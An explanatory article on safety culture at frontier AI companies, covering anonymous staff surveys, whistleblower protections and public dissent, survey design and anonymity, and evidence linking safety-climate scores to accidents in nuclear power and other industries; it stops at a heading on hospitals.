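# Safety culture in AI companies: staff surveys, whistleblower rewards and public disagreement by employees

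## What safety culture means and why the staff of AI companies matter to it

Safety culture is the set of shared values and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety when it conflicts with speed, cost or profit. The idea comes from nuclear power, and researchers and employees have since applied it to frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Staff at these companies often learn of a safety problem before the board, regulators or the public. Ways of getting what they know to somebody who can act on it include anonymous staff surveys, rewards and protections for whistleblowers (current or former workers who report wrongdoing or danger), and open disagreement by employees with their company's policy. Older industries tried versions of all three long before any AI company did.

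### Culture and climate

An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. For the next five years, writers on nuclear safety used it without agreeing on what it meant or how to assess it. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (INSAG-4, 1991) then defined it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" through which nuclear safety issues get, "as an overriding priority", the attention their significance warrants. The agency's 2016 version, given in ICRPaedia's glossary entry on radiological protection, *Safety culture* (2019), widens the wording from nuclear plants to "protection and safety" in general.

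In *What is safety culture?*, the British rail safety body RSSB lists several definitions and concludes that none is universal. One is "the way we do things around here". Even a reckless company has a way of doing things, so by this definition every company has a safety culture. The IAEA's definition, by contrast, sets a standard that a company can fail. A company with a large safety team and a long list of tests still fails it if the launch date takes priority whenever it conflicts with safety.

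The 1991 definition has two parts, a framework that managers build and how staff respond to it. The framework includes incentives that do not reward output alone, and discipline that does not lead people to hide their mistakes. The IAEA's advisers wanted staff above all to have a "questioning attitude", the habit of asking what could go wrong before starting a task. They also expected every manager who read their list to reply that the plant already did all this. Because attitudes are intangible, the advisers told assessors to look for visible signs, such as whether people follow the procedure when a quicker method is available and whether they stop and think when something unforeseen happens.

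Safety climate is what staff say about safety priorities at one moment, and it is the part of safety culture that a questionnaire can measure. If most of a company's engineers report in March that they could delay a launch over a safety worry, their answers describe the climate. Whether anyone does delay the launch in June, when a competitor's model is already on sale, depends on the culture, and the March answers are only indirect evidence about that.

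### Why insiders matter more in AI

Nuclear plants also have outside oversight. The IAEA's advisers assumed there would be a regulator with its own staff, funds and legal powers, and with local representatives who deal directly with the plant's managers. The IAEA also visits nuclear sites to assess their safety culture by reviewing documents and procedures and interviewing staff, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Frontier AI has had much less outside oversight. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) considered ways other than whistleblowing for a government to learn of a dangerous model, such as safety evaluations before release, third-party audits and reports of harmful incidents. They wrote that, as of mid-2025, the United States had mostly not made these mandatory. They added that often only the people who helped build a model will be able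 to identify its risks.

Outsiders have no access to some models, because a company can use a new model for its own work without releasing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that this practice, known as internal deployment, can endanger society even though the public never uses the model. It recommends whistleblower channels, alongside incident monitoring, for threats that might otherwise go undetected.

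Speed makes the problem worse. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, compared AI development with past disasters and found "permanent rush" among the recurring conditions. At Chernobyl, operators delayed a planned safety test for many hours so that the reactor could keep supplying factories with end-of-quarter quotas to meet. The late shift then ran the test without recognising how hazardous the reactor's condition had become. Kroll and colleagues see the same pressure in AI, in talk of a race, rapid product cycles and safety reviews that have no power of veto. They offer these as parallels and did not measure them. TheWrap's *AI Employees Should Have a 'Right To Warn' About Looming Trouble* does quote an insider, Jan Leike, who had co-led the OpenAI team responsible for keeping future superhuman systems under control. He said in 2024 that "safety culture and processes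 have taken a back seat to shiny products". This is one departing manager's view, but he was well placed to form it.

A further difference concerns the law. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose routine evaluation reveals that its new model, with a little coaxing past its safeguards, can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to match its rivals, the company adds protections that its own staff think easy to get around, misdescribes the test results in public and releases the model. Has it broken the law? After a disaster a prosecutor might find a charge that sticks, but beforehand the answer is highly uncertain. An employee who reports the matter therefore cannot count on a law that protects only reports of illegal acts, a gap that the "Right to Warn" open letter by AI company staff had pointed to in 2024. LawAI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California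 Policy Working Group* (2025) go one step further and ask for protection even where the danger violates no company policy. (LawAI also published Bullock and Arnold's article, so this is one institute's position and not two independent ones.)

Insiders mattered in the older industries too. Kroll and colleagues stress that in the disasters they reviewed somebody usually knew of the hazard beforehand, and Bullock and Arnold note that whistleblowers remain a valuable source even in securities trading, which regulators watch closely. Insiders arguably matter more in AI because there are few other sources of information. That argument would weaken, though probably not disappear, if governments sent inspectors into the companies.

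### One concern, five steps

An invented example shows where a concern can get lost. A company is ten days from releasing a model. Its safety framework, the published rules for testing its models for severe risks, requires a three-week test of whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The manager in charge decides that last year's result, from a weaker model, is sufficient.

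First, someone has to notice the problem. An engineer checking the release file sees an old date on the result. She notices because she has access to the file and knows what the framework requires, which is true of perhaps a dozen people in the company. She could equally be a contractor, and her position would then be less secure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats it as an open question whether whistleblower protections should cover people who are not employees.

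She then has to decide whether to speak. She may be wrong, because there could be a good reason for the substitution that nobody has told her. If she is right, she risks her job and her standing with colleagues, while the benefit goes almost entirely to strangers. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) assembled cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 to learn what motivates people at this point and afterwards. They concluded that a government whistleblower programme will work better if it has enough staff and money, and if it pays whistleblowers, protects them, lets them stay anonymous and advises them before they commit themselves. Because all the cases are of people who became whistleblowers, they are better evidence of what those people went through than of what would have persuaded the ones who kept quiet.

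She then needs a way to report the problem. She could tell her manager, but her manager may be the person who skipped the test. Some companies provide another channel. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored a version of Anthropic's framework that let staff report suspected breaches anonymously to a designated officer and promised a route to the board for reports about that officer. The framework received 90% for "speak-up culture" but only 50% for "risk culture", where the assessors found cybersecurity training and little detail on anything broader. Both scores are for written commitments, which are much easier to assess than behaviour.

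The fourth step is a response. The company might run the test, explain convincingly why it need not, or argue the finding away. Kroll and colleagues describe a stress test in which Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found that the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates. The first three steps (noticing, speaking and finding a channel) had gone well enough, but the risk staff then changed the core assumptions in their model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed.

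Finally, outsiders may learn of the problem from the company, a regulator or the press. Otherwise, they find out when something goes wrong.

| Step | What can stop the concern | What the three measures can do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | Few people have both the access and the knowledge | Very little; a survey can check whether staff know the rules |
| Decides to speak | Fear of retaliation, nothing to gain | Protections lower the cost and rewards add a benefit; a survey makes a small admission nearly free |
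| Finds a channel | The only route runs through the person responsible | A government whistleblower programme opens a route outside the company |
| Gets a response | Managers ignore the report or explain it away | Open disagreement makes silence more awkward; a survey can count unanswered concerns |
| Outsiders learn | Secrecy, contracts, loyalty | A whistleblower can inform a regulator; open disagreement and published survey results inform the public |

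The measures in the table provide different kinds of information, but none of them obliges anyone to run a skipped test. If 30 of 200 staff report in a survey that they have seen a colleague skip a required test, executives learn that they have a problem but not which test was skipped. A whistleblower's report can name the test, the manager and the date. Open disagreement falls somewhere between the two. Without revealing anything confidential about this model, the engineer could argue in public that old results should never stand in for new ones, but readers would have to guess why she had raised the issue.

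### A tentative list from 2024

The three measures came up together in an online discussion of how to grade AI companies. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) announced a website on 30 April 2024 that scored frontier companies on their safety practices. Stein-Perlman described the project as unfunded and entirely his own. One reader proposed adding a transparency category, covering whether a company encourages whistleblowing and whether it reports bad news about safety as well as good. That raised the question of what a company could publish to show that its safety culture was adequate, preferably something outsiders could check without much judgement.

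The reply's writer admitted to having no well-formed thoughts on the topic, then brainstormed some ideas. Companies could conduct and publish anonymous surveys of employee attitudes to safety, an idea that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI later included as one indicator of a healthy risk culture. They could encourage executives, employees and board members to blog regularly about governance, including their disagreements over important policies. They could also officially encourage whistleblowers inside and outside the company, for instance with money, and report regularly on safety commitments, such as how much computing power each safety team had received.

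One of the less conspicuous items on the list, a public promise by the company to report negative safety news, applies directly to dangers that break no law. A manager who then buried a bad result would be breaking a stated commitment, and a whistleblower could point to the broken promise. But the company writes the promise and can withdraw it. Another commenter under the same announcement complained that the site already gave too much credit for voluntary commitments, which are easy to break. The list's writer offered no evidence that any of the items would work, and did not claim to have any.

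### Why culture does not arise by itself

The researcher David Manheim wrote about safety culture in AI in a 2023 manuscript, *Building a Culture of Safety for AI*, and in a forum post about it, *"Safety Culture for AI" is important, but isn't going to be easy*. Manheim argues that other safety measures depend on culture. Audits and standards help people who care about safety, but they turn into box-ticking where people don't, as when carmakers cheat on emissions tests.

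Manheim was pessimistic mostly because AI differs from the industries that have built a safety culture. Such a culture usually needs agreement about the risks, and AI researchers had none. People also stay careful when danger is immediate, but most AI risks seemed rare, lay in the future or fell on somebody else. Pilots and plant operators maintain safe habits through checklists and drills for known hazards, and it was unclear what drill would prepare people for a hazard nobody had yet met. AI companies also inherited their norms from academia, where few people think about the risks of their own work, and from start-ups that prize speed, and cultures are hard to change once formed. Manheim did see some promise in red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), systematic risk analysis and audits, which could at least make a lack of safety common knowledge.

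Manheim writes of culture as something a determined industry could build. Kroll and colleagues are more doubtful and, following the sociologist Susan Silbey, object to engineers who treat culture like an operating system that a company can install. They describe culture as a "permitting frame", which can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to override a senior one. But whether the override holds depends on the organisation having already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger one. In their account, permission to raise a concern does not avert the outcome unless there is a prior agreement to treat that kind of concern as decisive, so that nobody has to win the argument again each time. They also doubt the value of official critics. In experiments on group decisions, an appointed devil's advocate had limited effect when the others saw the dissent as a procedural exercise.

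They worked backwards from disasters, so their evidence leaves out companies that rushed and suppressed bad news without having one. It therefore cannot show how much any one habit raises the odds of an accident. The narrower claim, that speaking up is not enough without authority behind it, needs less evidence, and even a single case like Silicon Valley Bank strongly supports it.

They also give an example of prior agreement from the technology industry. Engineers who keep large online services running often work with an "error budget", a limit on failures that managers accept in advance. When a service exceeds it, the team postpones new features. Executives can usually override the rule, but doing so is deliberately onerous and requires a written post-mortem. The equivalent in the invented case would be a rule that no model ships without a current weapons test, and a named person who can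 hold the release. The engineer's report would then trigger a decision the company had already made.

The comparison is less encouraging than it looks, because an outage costs the company money, while much of the harm from a skipped weapons test would fall on other people. Where safety conflicts with a firm's interests in this way, Kroll and colleagues think the firm has to be constrained from outside, through regulation and protected reporting like that in aviation and medicine. They do think staff have one source of leverage. Companies compete fiercely for leading AI developers, who choose employers partly by how serious about safety they seem, so engineers may leave a firm that ignores their concerns.

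## How an anonymous safety survey works in an AI company

An anonymous survey reaches current employees, including those who would never file a report, and shows how many of them share a concern. An engineer who resigns over an ignored concern also gives her employer useful information, but it comes late. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covered a government-commissioned report whose co-author called the level of concern "difficult to overstate". That may well have been true, but it doesn't show whether a dozen people were worried or a thousand.

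All staff receive the same short list of statements and mark how far they agree with each one. A third party then adds up the answers without learning who gave them.

### Who runs it

A company can run the survey through its human resources department, which has the full staff list and so knows how many people were invited and how many answered. But the department also chooses the wording and timing, and an engineer who distrusts management has little reason to trust a form that management wrote. Hiring an outside survey firm solves part of this problem, provided the contract forbids the firm from handing over individual answers.

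A nonprofit can survey staff without the company's consent, but it then has no staff list and must find its own way to reach people and check that they work where they say they do. The company may also object. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* quotes Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports concerned insiders. Koch said that an AI company he declined to name had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for openness about whistleblowing systems.

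Even if an outside firm runs the survey, someone at the company has to commission it and receive the results. Two candidates are described in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Measure 8.1, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, a board-level committee oversees how the company manages severe risks, and an executive who does not also run research or products monitors the work. The code does not assign a survey to either of them, but the committee is a natural owner, since a head of product with a launch date to meet should not be able to edit the questions.

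### What staff rate

Measure 8.3 of the code commits signatories to promoting a healthy risk culture and gives seven examples of indicators. One is that anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks (severe risks from the most capable models), know the channels for doing so, and understand the company's safety framework. Other examples include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking and reporting channels that staff actually use. The code sets no pass mark for the survey indicator, and because the indicators are only examples, a company can sign the code without surveying anyone and rely on the others.

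The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies twice a year, describes best practice as at least one anonymised survey in which 70% or more of staff agree that "I can raise safety concerns without fear". The institute also expects no credible case of retaliation in the past 24 months. Its note gives no reason for choosing 70%, no minimum reply rate and no breakdown by team. The institute did not ask companies for the survey figure in its previous edition, where none of the 16 questions in *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) was about a staff survey.

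Neither standard comes with a questionnaire. These eight statements would suit an AI company, with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

1. I can raise a concern about the safety of our models without fear.
2. I know how to report a safety concern if my own manager is responsible for the problem.
3. I could explain which tests our safety framework requires before a release.
4. When a required test and a launch date conflict, the test takes priority.
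5. In the past six months I kept a safety concern to myself because raising it seemed risky for my career.
6. The last time someone on my team raised a safety concern, they got a reply that explained the decision.
7. Models that we use only inside the company go through safety checks before staff start using them.
8. What the company says in public about its safety testing matches what I see at work.

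The first three statements cover what Measure 8.3 mentions. Most of the others are about practices and events, because people tend to judge an atmosphere more generously than something that happened. An engineer may sincerely feel free to speak and still remember a meeting in April when she didn't. The statement about keeping quiet is worded so that agreement is a bad sign, which also helps to identify people who tick the same box for every statement. Every statement also needs a "don't know" option, because an engineer who has never seen a colleague raise a concern can't honestly answer a statement about the reply.

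Each statement should also cover only one thing. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reported a poll by a commercial agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. The poll combined safety, capability and accuracy concerns, so a product manager who kept quiet about an exaggerated demo would count the same as an engineer who kept quiet about a skipped weapons-risk test. The figure is also a poor guide to frontier AI companies because "AI workers" is a broad group and people with complaints have more reason to answer.

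### Keeping a small team anonymous

The overall result in a company of 3,000 doesn't reveal how any one person answered, but a manager who sees the results for her team of six could work out who said what. To prevent this, companies commonly set a minimum group size, often five or ten replies. If a team falls below it, the software combines its results with a neighbouring team's instead of showing them separately.

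Subtraction can reveal answers that a minimum group size of five is meant to hide. Suppose 24 people in a department of 30 agree with a statement, and the report also shows that 23 of the 26 people in its largest team agree. Readers can work out that only one of the remaining four agreed. Whoever prepares the tables has to look for such cases and hide a second figure. Unanimous answers also identify people. If none of the six members of a team agree that it is safe to speak up, the team is large enough to report, but the manager learns how each of them answered. Reporting "fewer than half agree" instead of 0% prevents this and loses little information.

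An employee's office, job title, seniority and year of joining may together describe exactly one person, so a careful survey asks for job function and very little other background information. Written comments are often the most useful part of a survey and the most likely to identify the respondent. In an AI company, a manager could give a language model the comments and a few months of chat messages and ask who wrote each comment. It is safer for the outside firm to paraphrase the comments before anyone at the company reads them.

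The type of survey link also affects anonymity. A personal link stops people from answering twice, but somebody then holds a record that connects names to answers, so the survey is confidential at best, rather than anonymous. A shared link avoids that record but lets one person answer repeatedly. A compromise is a single-use code that the system marks as used and does not store with the answers.

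Engineers are likely to check whether the survey is really anonymous, and they may have reason to. *AI Companies*, by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, cites a former insider who said that managers automatically learned who had taken part in training on internal whistleblowing. One person who answered the group's insider survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from official channels, not dismissal. Even without the answers, a list of who has replied could lead to such consequences, so managers should not see that either.

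### Scoring, and the people who do not reply

The most useful score is the share of replies that agree (4 or 5), with a 3 counted as not agreeing. An average can hide the people who disagree. A team of ten averages 4 if everyone answers 4, but also if seven answer 5, two answer 2 and one answers 1, in which case three people are afraid. Combining all eight statements into one index has the same problem, because knowing the safety framework well does not make up for being afraid to mention a breach of it.

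Even a well-chosen score covers only the people who answered. Suppose 600 people in a company of 1,000 reply, and 85% of them agree that they can raise concerns without fear. Then 510 people agree, 90 don't, and the views of the other 400 are unknown. True agreement across the company could be anywhere from 51%, if all 400 would have disagreed, to 91%, if all of them would have agreed.

In general, if the reply rate is *r* and the agreement rate among those who reply is *a*, the true share of staff who agree lies between *ra* and *ra* + (1 − *r*). The width of that range equals the share who didn't reply, here 40 percentage points, and it doesn't shrink in a larger company.

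Both ends of the range are unlikely, but the benchmark of 70% falls well inside it. For 700 people to agree, at least 190 of the 400 who did not reply (47.5%) would have to agree. That seems plausible if they were busy, but much less so if they ignored the survey because they did not believe it was anonymous, and that distrust is part of what the survey was meant to measure. If 85% of those who reply agree, the company needs a reply rate of about 82% to be sure that 70% of all staff agree. At a reply rate of 60%, even unanimous agreement among those who reply would not be enough.

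Surveys run from outside a company can have far lower reply rates. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports that about a tenth of the people contacted answered a survey on AI risk by the research group AI Impacts, which still produced 1,489 replies. If 10% of people reply to a survey and 85% of them agree with a statement, the true share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 8.5% to 98.5%. A large number of replies is reassuring only if the people who replied resemble those who did not.

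### The safety team inside the average

Suppose now that everyone replies. A company has 2,940 staff outside its safety team, and 90% of them (2,646 people) agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. In the 60-person safety team, only 45% (27 people) agree. Across the whole company, 2,673 out of 3,000 people agree, or 89%. If nobody on the safety team had agreed, the company-wide figure would still have been 88%.

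This company does very well by the 70% benchmark. But the 60 people in the safety team run the tests for dangerous capabilities, and many of the other 2,940 employees may never have had a safety concern to raise. The survey statement is close to hypothetical for a recruiter or an accountant.

The company should report results separately for safety, security, research and product staff, since each group is usually large enough to keep individual answers anonymous. A bad result for one team can also be clear even when many of its members don't reply. If 36 of the 60 safety staff reply and 16 of them agree with a statement, between 27% and 67% of the whole team agree with it, so the team misses a 70% target whatever the other 24 think.

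### Who sees the results

Only the outside firm should ever hold individual answers. The board committee needs the full breakdown by function and should get it directly from the firm, not through the executives whose work the survey covers. Staff should see the company-wide results and what the company plans to change soon afterwards, or fewer of them will respond next year. Team managers can see their own group's figures if the group is large enough to keep answers anonymous.

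A single percentage is almost useless to the public. Outsiders also need the exact wording of the questions, the dates of the survey, the previous year's figures, and separate results for safety staff and everybody else. To work out a range like 51% to 91%, they need the number of people invited and the number who replied. Written comments should stay private, partly because they may describe security weaknesses.

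A regulator could see more than the public does. Signatories of the EU code keep records of their risk-management measures and must show them to the EU's AI Office on request. A company that cites a survey as evidence of a healthy risk culture should presumably expect the office to ask for the full results.

### What companies and outsiders have done so far

As of December 2026, no frontier AI company appears to have published the results of a safety-culture survey, though some may well run such surveys and keep the results private. AIWI grades the openness of whistleblowing systems at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral. None of the six reached the top level, which requires evidence that a system works, such as anonymous surveys of whether staff know about it and trust it. The Future of Life Institute's evidence on reporting culture at nine companies, collected up to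 June 2026, consists largely of dismissals, lawsuits, leaks and contract disputes, and includes no company surveys.

AIWI argues that publication would not be unusual, citing a study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics about whistleblowing cases. This precedent is weaker than it looks, because the number of reports a company receives doesn't show what its staff think of the system. AIWI itself warns that a low number is not necessarily good.

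xAI has put a staff survey into its safety framework, but on another subject. The version that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed provides for surveying employees about how they expect AI to progress. The assessors found this in none of the other 11 frameworks and gave xAI 50% for risk culture, the same score as Anthropic. Forecasts of this kind have a use. The EU code requires companies to estimate when their models will reach higher levels of risk, and allows them to draw on surveys in doing so. But an engineer can predict next year's capabilities accurately and still be afraid to say that this year's test was inadequate. xAI could add the statement about fear to the same form at almost no cost.

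The best-known attempts to survey staff on speaking up have come from outside the companies. *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a 2025 interview with Koch on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, presented the results of AIWI's first survey of insiders. Most respondents did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy, and about half doubted that they could judge whether something they had seen was a serious concern. None were confident that regulators would understand a concern, and all wanted companies to publish their policies. Unanimous answers to two separate questions suggest that the respondents were few or like-minded, so the survey is decent evidence that these views exist inside the companies but weak evidence of how common they are.

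In 2026 AIWI opened a second survey, developed with Coventry University, to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. The core part takes five minutes and the extended part takes ten. The survey covers what concerns staff could raise, what stops them, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist. Every question is optional, including the one about where the respondent works. AIWI advises people to use a personal device and a private network. It has promised a report, but no results seem to be public yet.

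Since anybody could fill in an anonymous form, AIWI applies four checks. It recruits people through entry points that give a first indication of who they are, looks for odd patterns in how they move through the survey, includes trivia that only an insider would know, and afterwards removes answers that contradict one another. These checks should keep out most pranksters, but they would probably not stop a real employee from answering twice. The survey page also advertises "no metadata collection" but lists monitoring of metadata on survey completion among the checks. Both statements could be true if AIWI records only timing and clicks and nothing that identifies a device, but it does not explain this to respondents, who have good reason to notice the discrepancy.

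AIWI has no staff lists, so it cannot calculate a reply rate, and nobody can work out a range for the true figure. This is a larger limitation of the design, and AIWI can hardly avoid it. If many people leave the company question blank, the results will describe the industry and not any one employer.

### What an outside auditor could add

An auditor with access to the company could overcome much of this. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors examine AI companies as whole organisations, including their safety culture, which they would assess mainly through interviews. The paper describes four levels of assurance and recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors would spend months interviewing staff in safety, security, policy and product, and reading release checklists, records of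 decisions and logs of concerns that staff had escalated.

A survey would complement an auditor's interviews, which allow follow-up questions but reach few people and are not anonymous. The auditor could run the survey and use the company's staff list to calculate the reply rate, which AIWI lacks. Or the company could run it and the auditor could check it by comparing the invitation list with the payroll, recalculating the scores from the anonymised answers and looking for groups missing from the tables.

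The most valuable way to check survey answers is to compare them with company records. If 90% of staff say that required tests take priority over launch dates, the auditor can pull the files for the last five releases and look at the dates on the test results. In the invented case of the engineer who found last year's weapons test in a release file, this check would reveal the outdated test even if she had been too nervous to answer the survey.

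Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to reassess slow-changing matters such as culture periodically, and to carry out extra reviews after events such as a serious incident or a new release. They also worry about independence, since an auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to go easy on it. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. They concede that auditors working at the lower levels of assurance would probably catch honest mistakes but might miss deliberate deception. Surveys have the same weakness, since a company determined to fake one could probably fool an auditor who visits for three weeks.

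Few companies seem ready for any of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave seven of the 12 frameworks a score of zero for involving even an internal auditor. Measure 8.1 of the EU code, however, calls for an internal audit function or its equivalent, with external assurance "as appropriate".

### Coaching, flattery and shared blind spots

Managers can coach answers without threatening anybody. If a team leader mentions in the weekly meeting that "we really need a good score this year", everybody understands. Anonymity helps because the manager cannot check who complied. It also helps to keep the statements secret until the day of the survey and to add one about whether anybody suggested how to answer. Statements about events are harder to coach than statements about mood, because employees would have to lie to agree that the test took priority in March when it didn't.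 Some will lie anyway, which is why the comparison with release files matters.

Publishing the results makes staff more tempted to flatter their employer, and anonymity helps less with this problem. Many staff own shares in their employer, and a bad safety score in the newspapers could cost them money. In the poll that Mousicos reported, 40% of those who explained their silence said they feared losing equity. AIWI promises not to compare or rank companies, so that respondents have nothing to gain by making an employer look good, but this means outsiders learn nothing about any particular company.

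A company could measure how much the prospect of publication changes survey answers. It would tell a random half of its staff that it will publish their combined answers, tell the other half that only the board committee will see theirs, and keep both promises. If 88% of the first half and 74% of the second say they can speak without fear, that prospect is probably adding about 14 percentage points. The estimate would be rough because staff talk to each other. If the gap were large, it would be better to give the full results to a regulator and publish only the reply rate and a summary.

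The objection about blind spots is harder to answer because people who think a company reckless tend not to join it or not to stay. If 70 of 100 staff agree that safety comes first, and 20 of the 30 who disagree resign, agreement rises to 70 out of 80, or 87.5%, although nobody has changed their mind. Selection can also lower scores, so a company that attracts unusually worried people may score below a careless rival. This is a good reason to compare a company's results with its own earlier ones and to be wary of league tables.

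To correct for resignations, a company could also survey people who left in the past year and publish how many safety staff left. Contractors should get the survey too, since they have less invested in the company's view of itself. It also helps to ask whether a test took place or whether a colleague got a reply, rather than whether the risks are acceptable, because a shared belief decides how staff answer that question. These changes won't reveal dangers that nobody in the company has thought of. Finding those requires outsiders to examine the models directly.

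## What safety surveys have shown in other industries

Even a well-designed safety survey is of little use if its scores are unrelated to accidents. Researchers in other industries have spent decades comparing what staff say about safety with injuries, equipment failures and harm to patients. Workplaces with better scores generally have fewer accidents, but the relationship is modest, and part of it arises because accidents change how people answer the next survey.

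### Scores and injuries across industries

Most of these studies report a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. A correlation of 0 means a workplace's survey score doesn't help predict its accidents, and −1 means the score predicts them perfectly, with higher scores going with fewer accidents. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) pooled studies from construction, mining, health care, offshore oil and other industries. The correlation between a work group's average score and the group's accidents and injuries was −0.39, based on 13 samples with 421 groups. The correlation between individuals' scores and their own accidents was only −0.14, based on 27 samples with 27,639 people. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, about 15% for the groups and 2% for the individuals.

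Group averages probably predict accidents better than individual answers because one person's answers reflect temperament as well as the workplace, and averaging removes some of the effect of temperament. Accidents are also so rare that most people have none in a given year, even where the safety climate is poor.

The same workers often supply both the survey scores and the accident counts, so someone who is fed up with the company may give it a low score and also remember more accidents. Christian and colleagues could check for this because some studies took their accident figures from medical or official records. At group level the correlation with those records was −0.42, against −0.21 for accidents that workers reported themselves (though only two samples used self-reports). Workers' discontent therefore doesn't explain the result. But official records can miss injuries. A US government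 audit suggested that workers leave up to two thirds of injuries unreported, partly because they fear discipline, so a workplace where people are afraid can appear safer in the records than it is.

### The problem of direction

Most of the studies that Christian and colleagues pooled measured safety climate and accidents at the same time. Suppose a forklift crushes a worker's foot in March, and in June the warehouse's staff give management a low score for its commitment to safety. A researcher who compares the June scores with the past year's injuries will find that low scores go with injuries, but this doesn't show that the scores predict injuries, because the injury came first.

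In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) sorted studies by whether the injuries came before or after the survey, and left out those where they couldn't tell. Earlier injuries had a correlation of −0.29 with later group scores (10 samples, 251 groups). Scores had a correlation of −0.24 with later injuries (11 samples, about 450 groups). With so few small studies, the difference between the two figures means little, but both effects seem to be real and of similar size.

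A correlation of −0.24 is a weak basis for judging any single workplace. If scores and injuries both follow a bell curve, about 58% of workplaces with below-average scores would later have above-average injuries, compared with 42% of those with above-average scores. The relationship also varied widely between studies. Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.65 to 0.18 depending on the setting, so in some places good scores may not go with fewer injuries.

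They also found that scores predicted injuries less well as the follow-up period grew longer, so an old survey is a poor guide to present danger. Staff perceptions of management's commitment to safety were the most dependable predictor, with a correlation of −0.30. Many questionnaires asked how dangerous the job was, which made the link with past injuries look stronger than it was. Answers to that question mostly reflect the work itself rather than how well it is managed, since firefighting is dangerous even in a well-run fire service.

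Measuring safety climate before accidents happen doesn't prove that climate causes them, either. A factory with worn-out machines may get poor survey scores one year and have accidents the next because the machines cause both.

### Nuclear power

The closest precedent for frontier AI is probably a study of nuclear power, where disasters are very rare. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) used a survey from the summer of 2010 that covered 63 US nuclear sites, 97% of those operating. The organisers picked about 100 people at random from each site's staff list, including long-term contractors. Of the 6,333 people invited, 48% responded, and 2,876 of the replies were usable.

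There had been no meltdowns at the plants, so the researchers checked the survey scores against smaller problems. They compared each site's average score with 11 performance measures that the regulator or the industry's own institute already collected, for the year of the survey and the year after.

| Measure of plant performance | Correlation, 2010 | Correlation, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
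| Safety allegations made to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings that point to wider weaknesses | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Findings about human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 |
| Findings about how the plant spots and fixes problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Recurring weaknesses the plant has not dealt with | −0.23 | −0.26* |
| Level of oversight imposed by the regulator | −0.23 | −0.30* |
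| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Accidents to workers | 0.01 | −0.25 |

*Statistically significant at the 5% level.*

Thirteen of the 22 correlations are statistically significant, where chance alone would produce about one, and all thirteen have the expected sign. The 2011 column is the better test of prediction, since part of 2010 had passed before anyone filled in the survey. But a plant that ran badly in 2010 was likely to run badly in 2011 too, and the study didn't adjust for that. Morrow and colleagues make no claim about cause. Some of the measures depend on inspectors' judgement, and an inspector who senses a bad atmosphere may look harder for faults.

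The rate of accidents to workers was the only measure with no significant link to the overall score in either year. A company may therefore learn little about the safety of its reactor by counting injuries such as sprained ankles. This also limits what the cross-industry studies can show, because most of the accidents they cover are injuries of this kind.

Some parts of the survey were more closely related to plant performance than others. Nearly everyone agreed with statements about their own sense of responsibility, such as that it was their job to raise nuclear safety concerns. These answers averaged 6.54 out of 7 and had little relationship with how the plant performed. Plants with higher scores for a questioning attitude tended to have fewer allegations made to the regulator the following year (a correlation of −0.48), as did plants where staff were more willing to raise concerns (−0.38).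 Surveys and whistleblower reports may therefore partly reflect the same problem, staff's reluctance to speak up inside the plant.

A good result for one questionnaire doesn't show that others work. *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power* reports that a scale designed to measure safety culture at one plant failed to distinguish between groups that should have differed.

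### Hospitals

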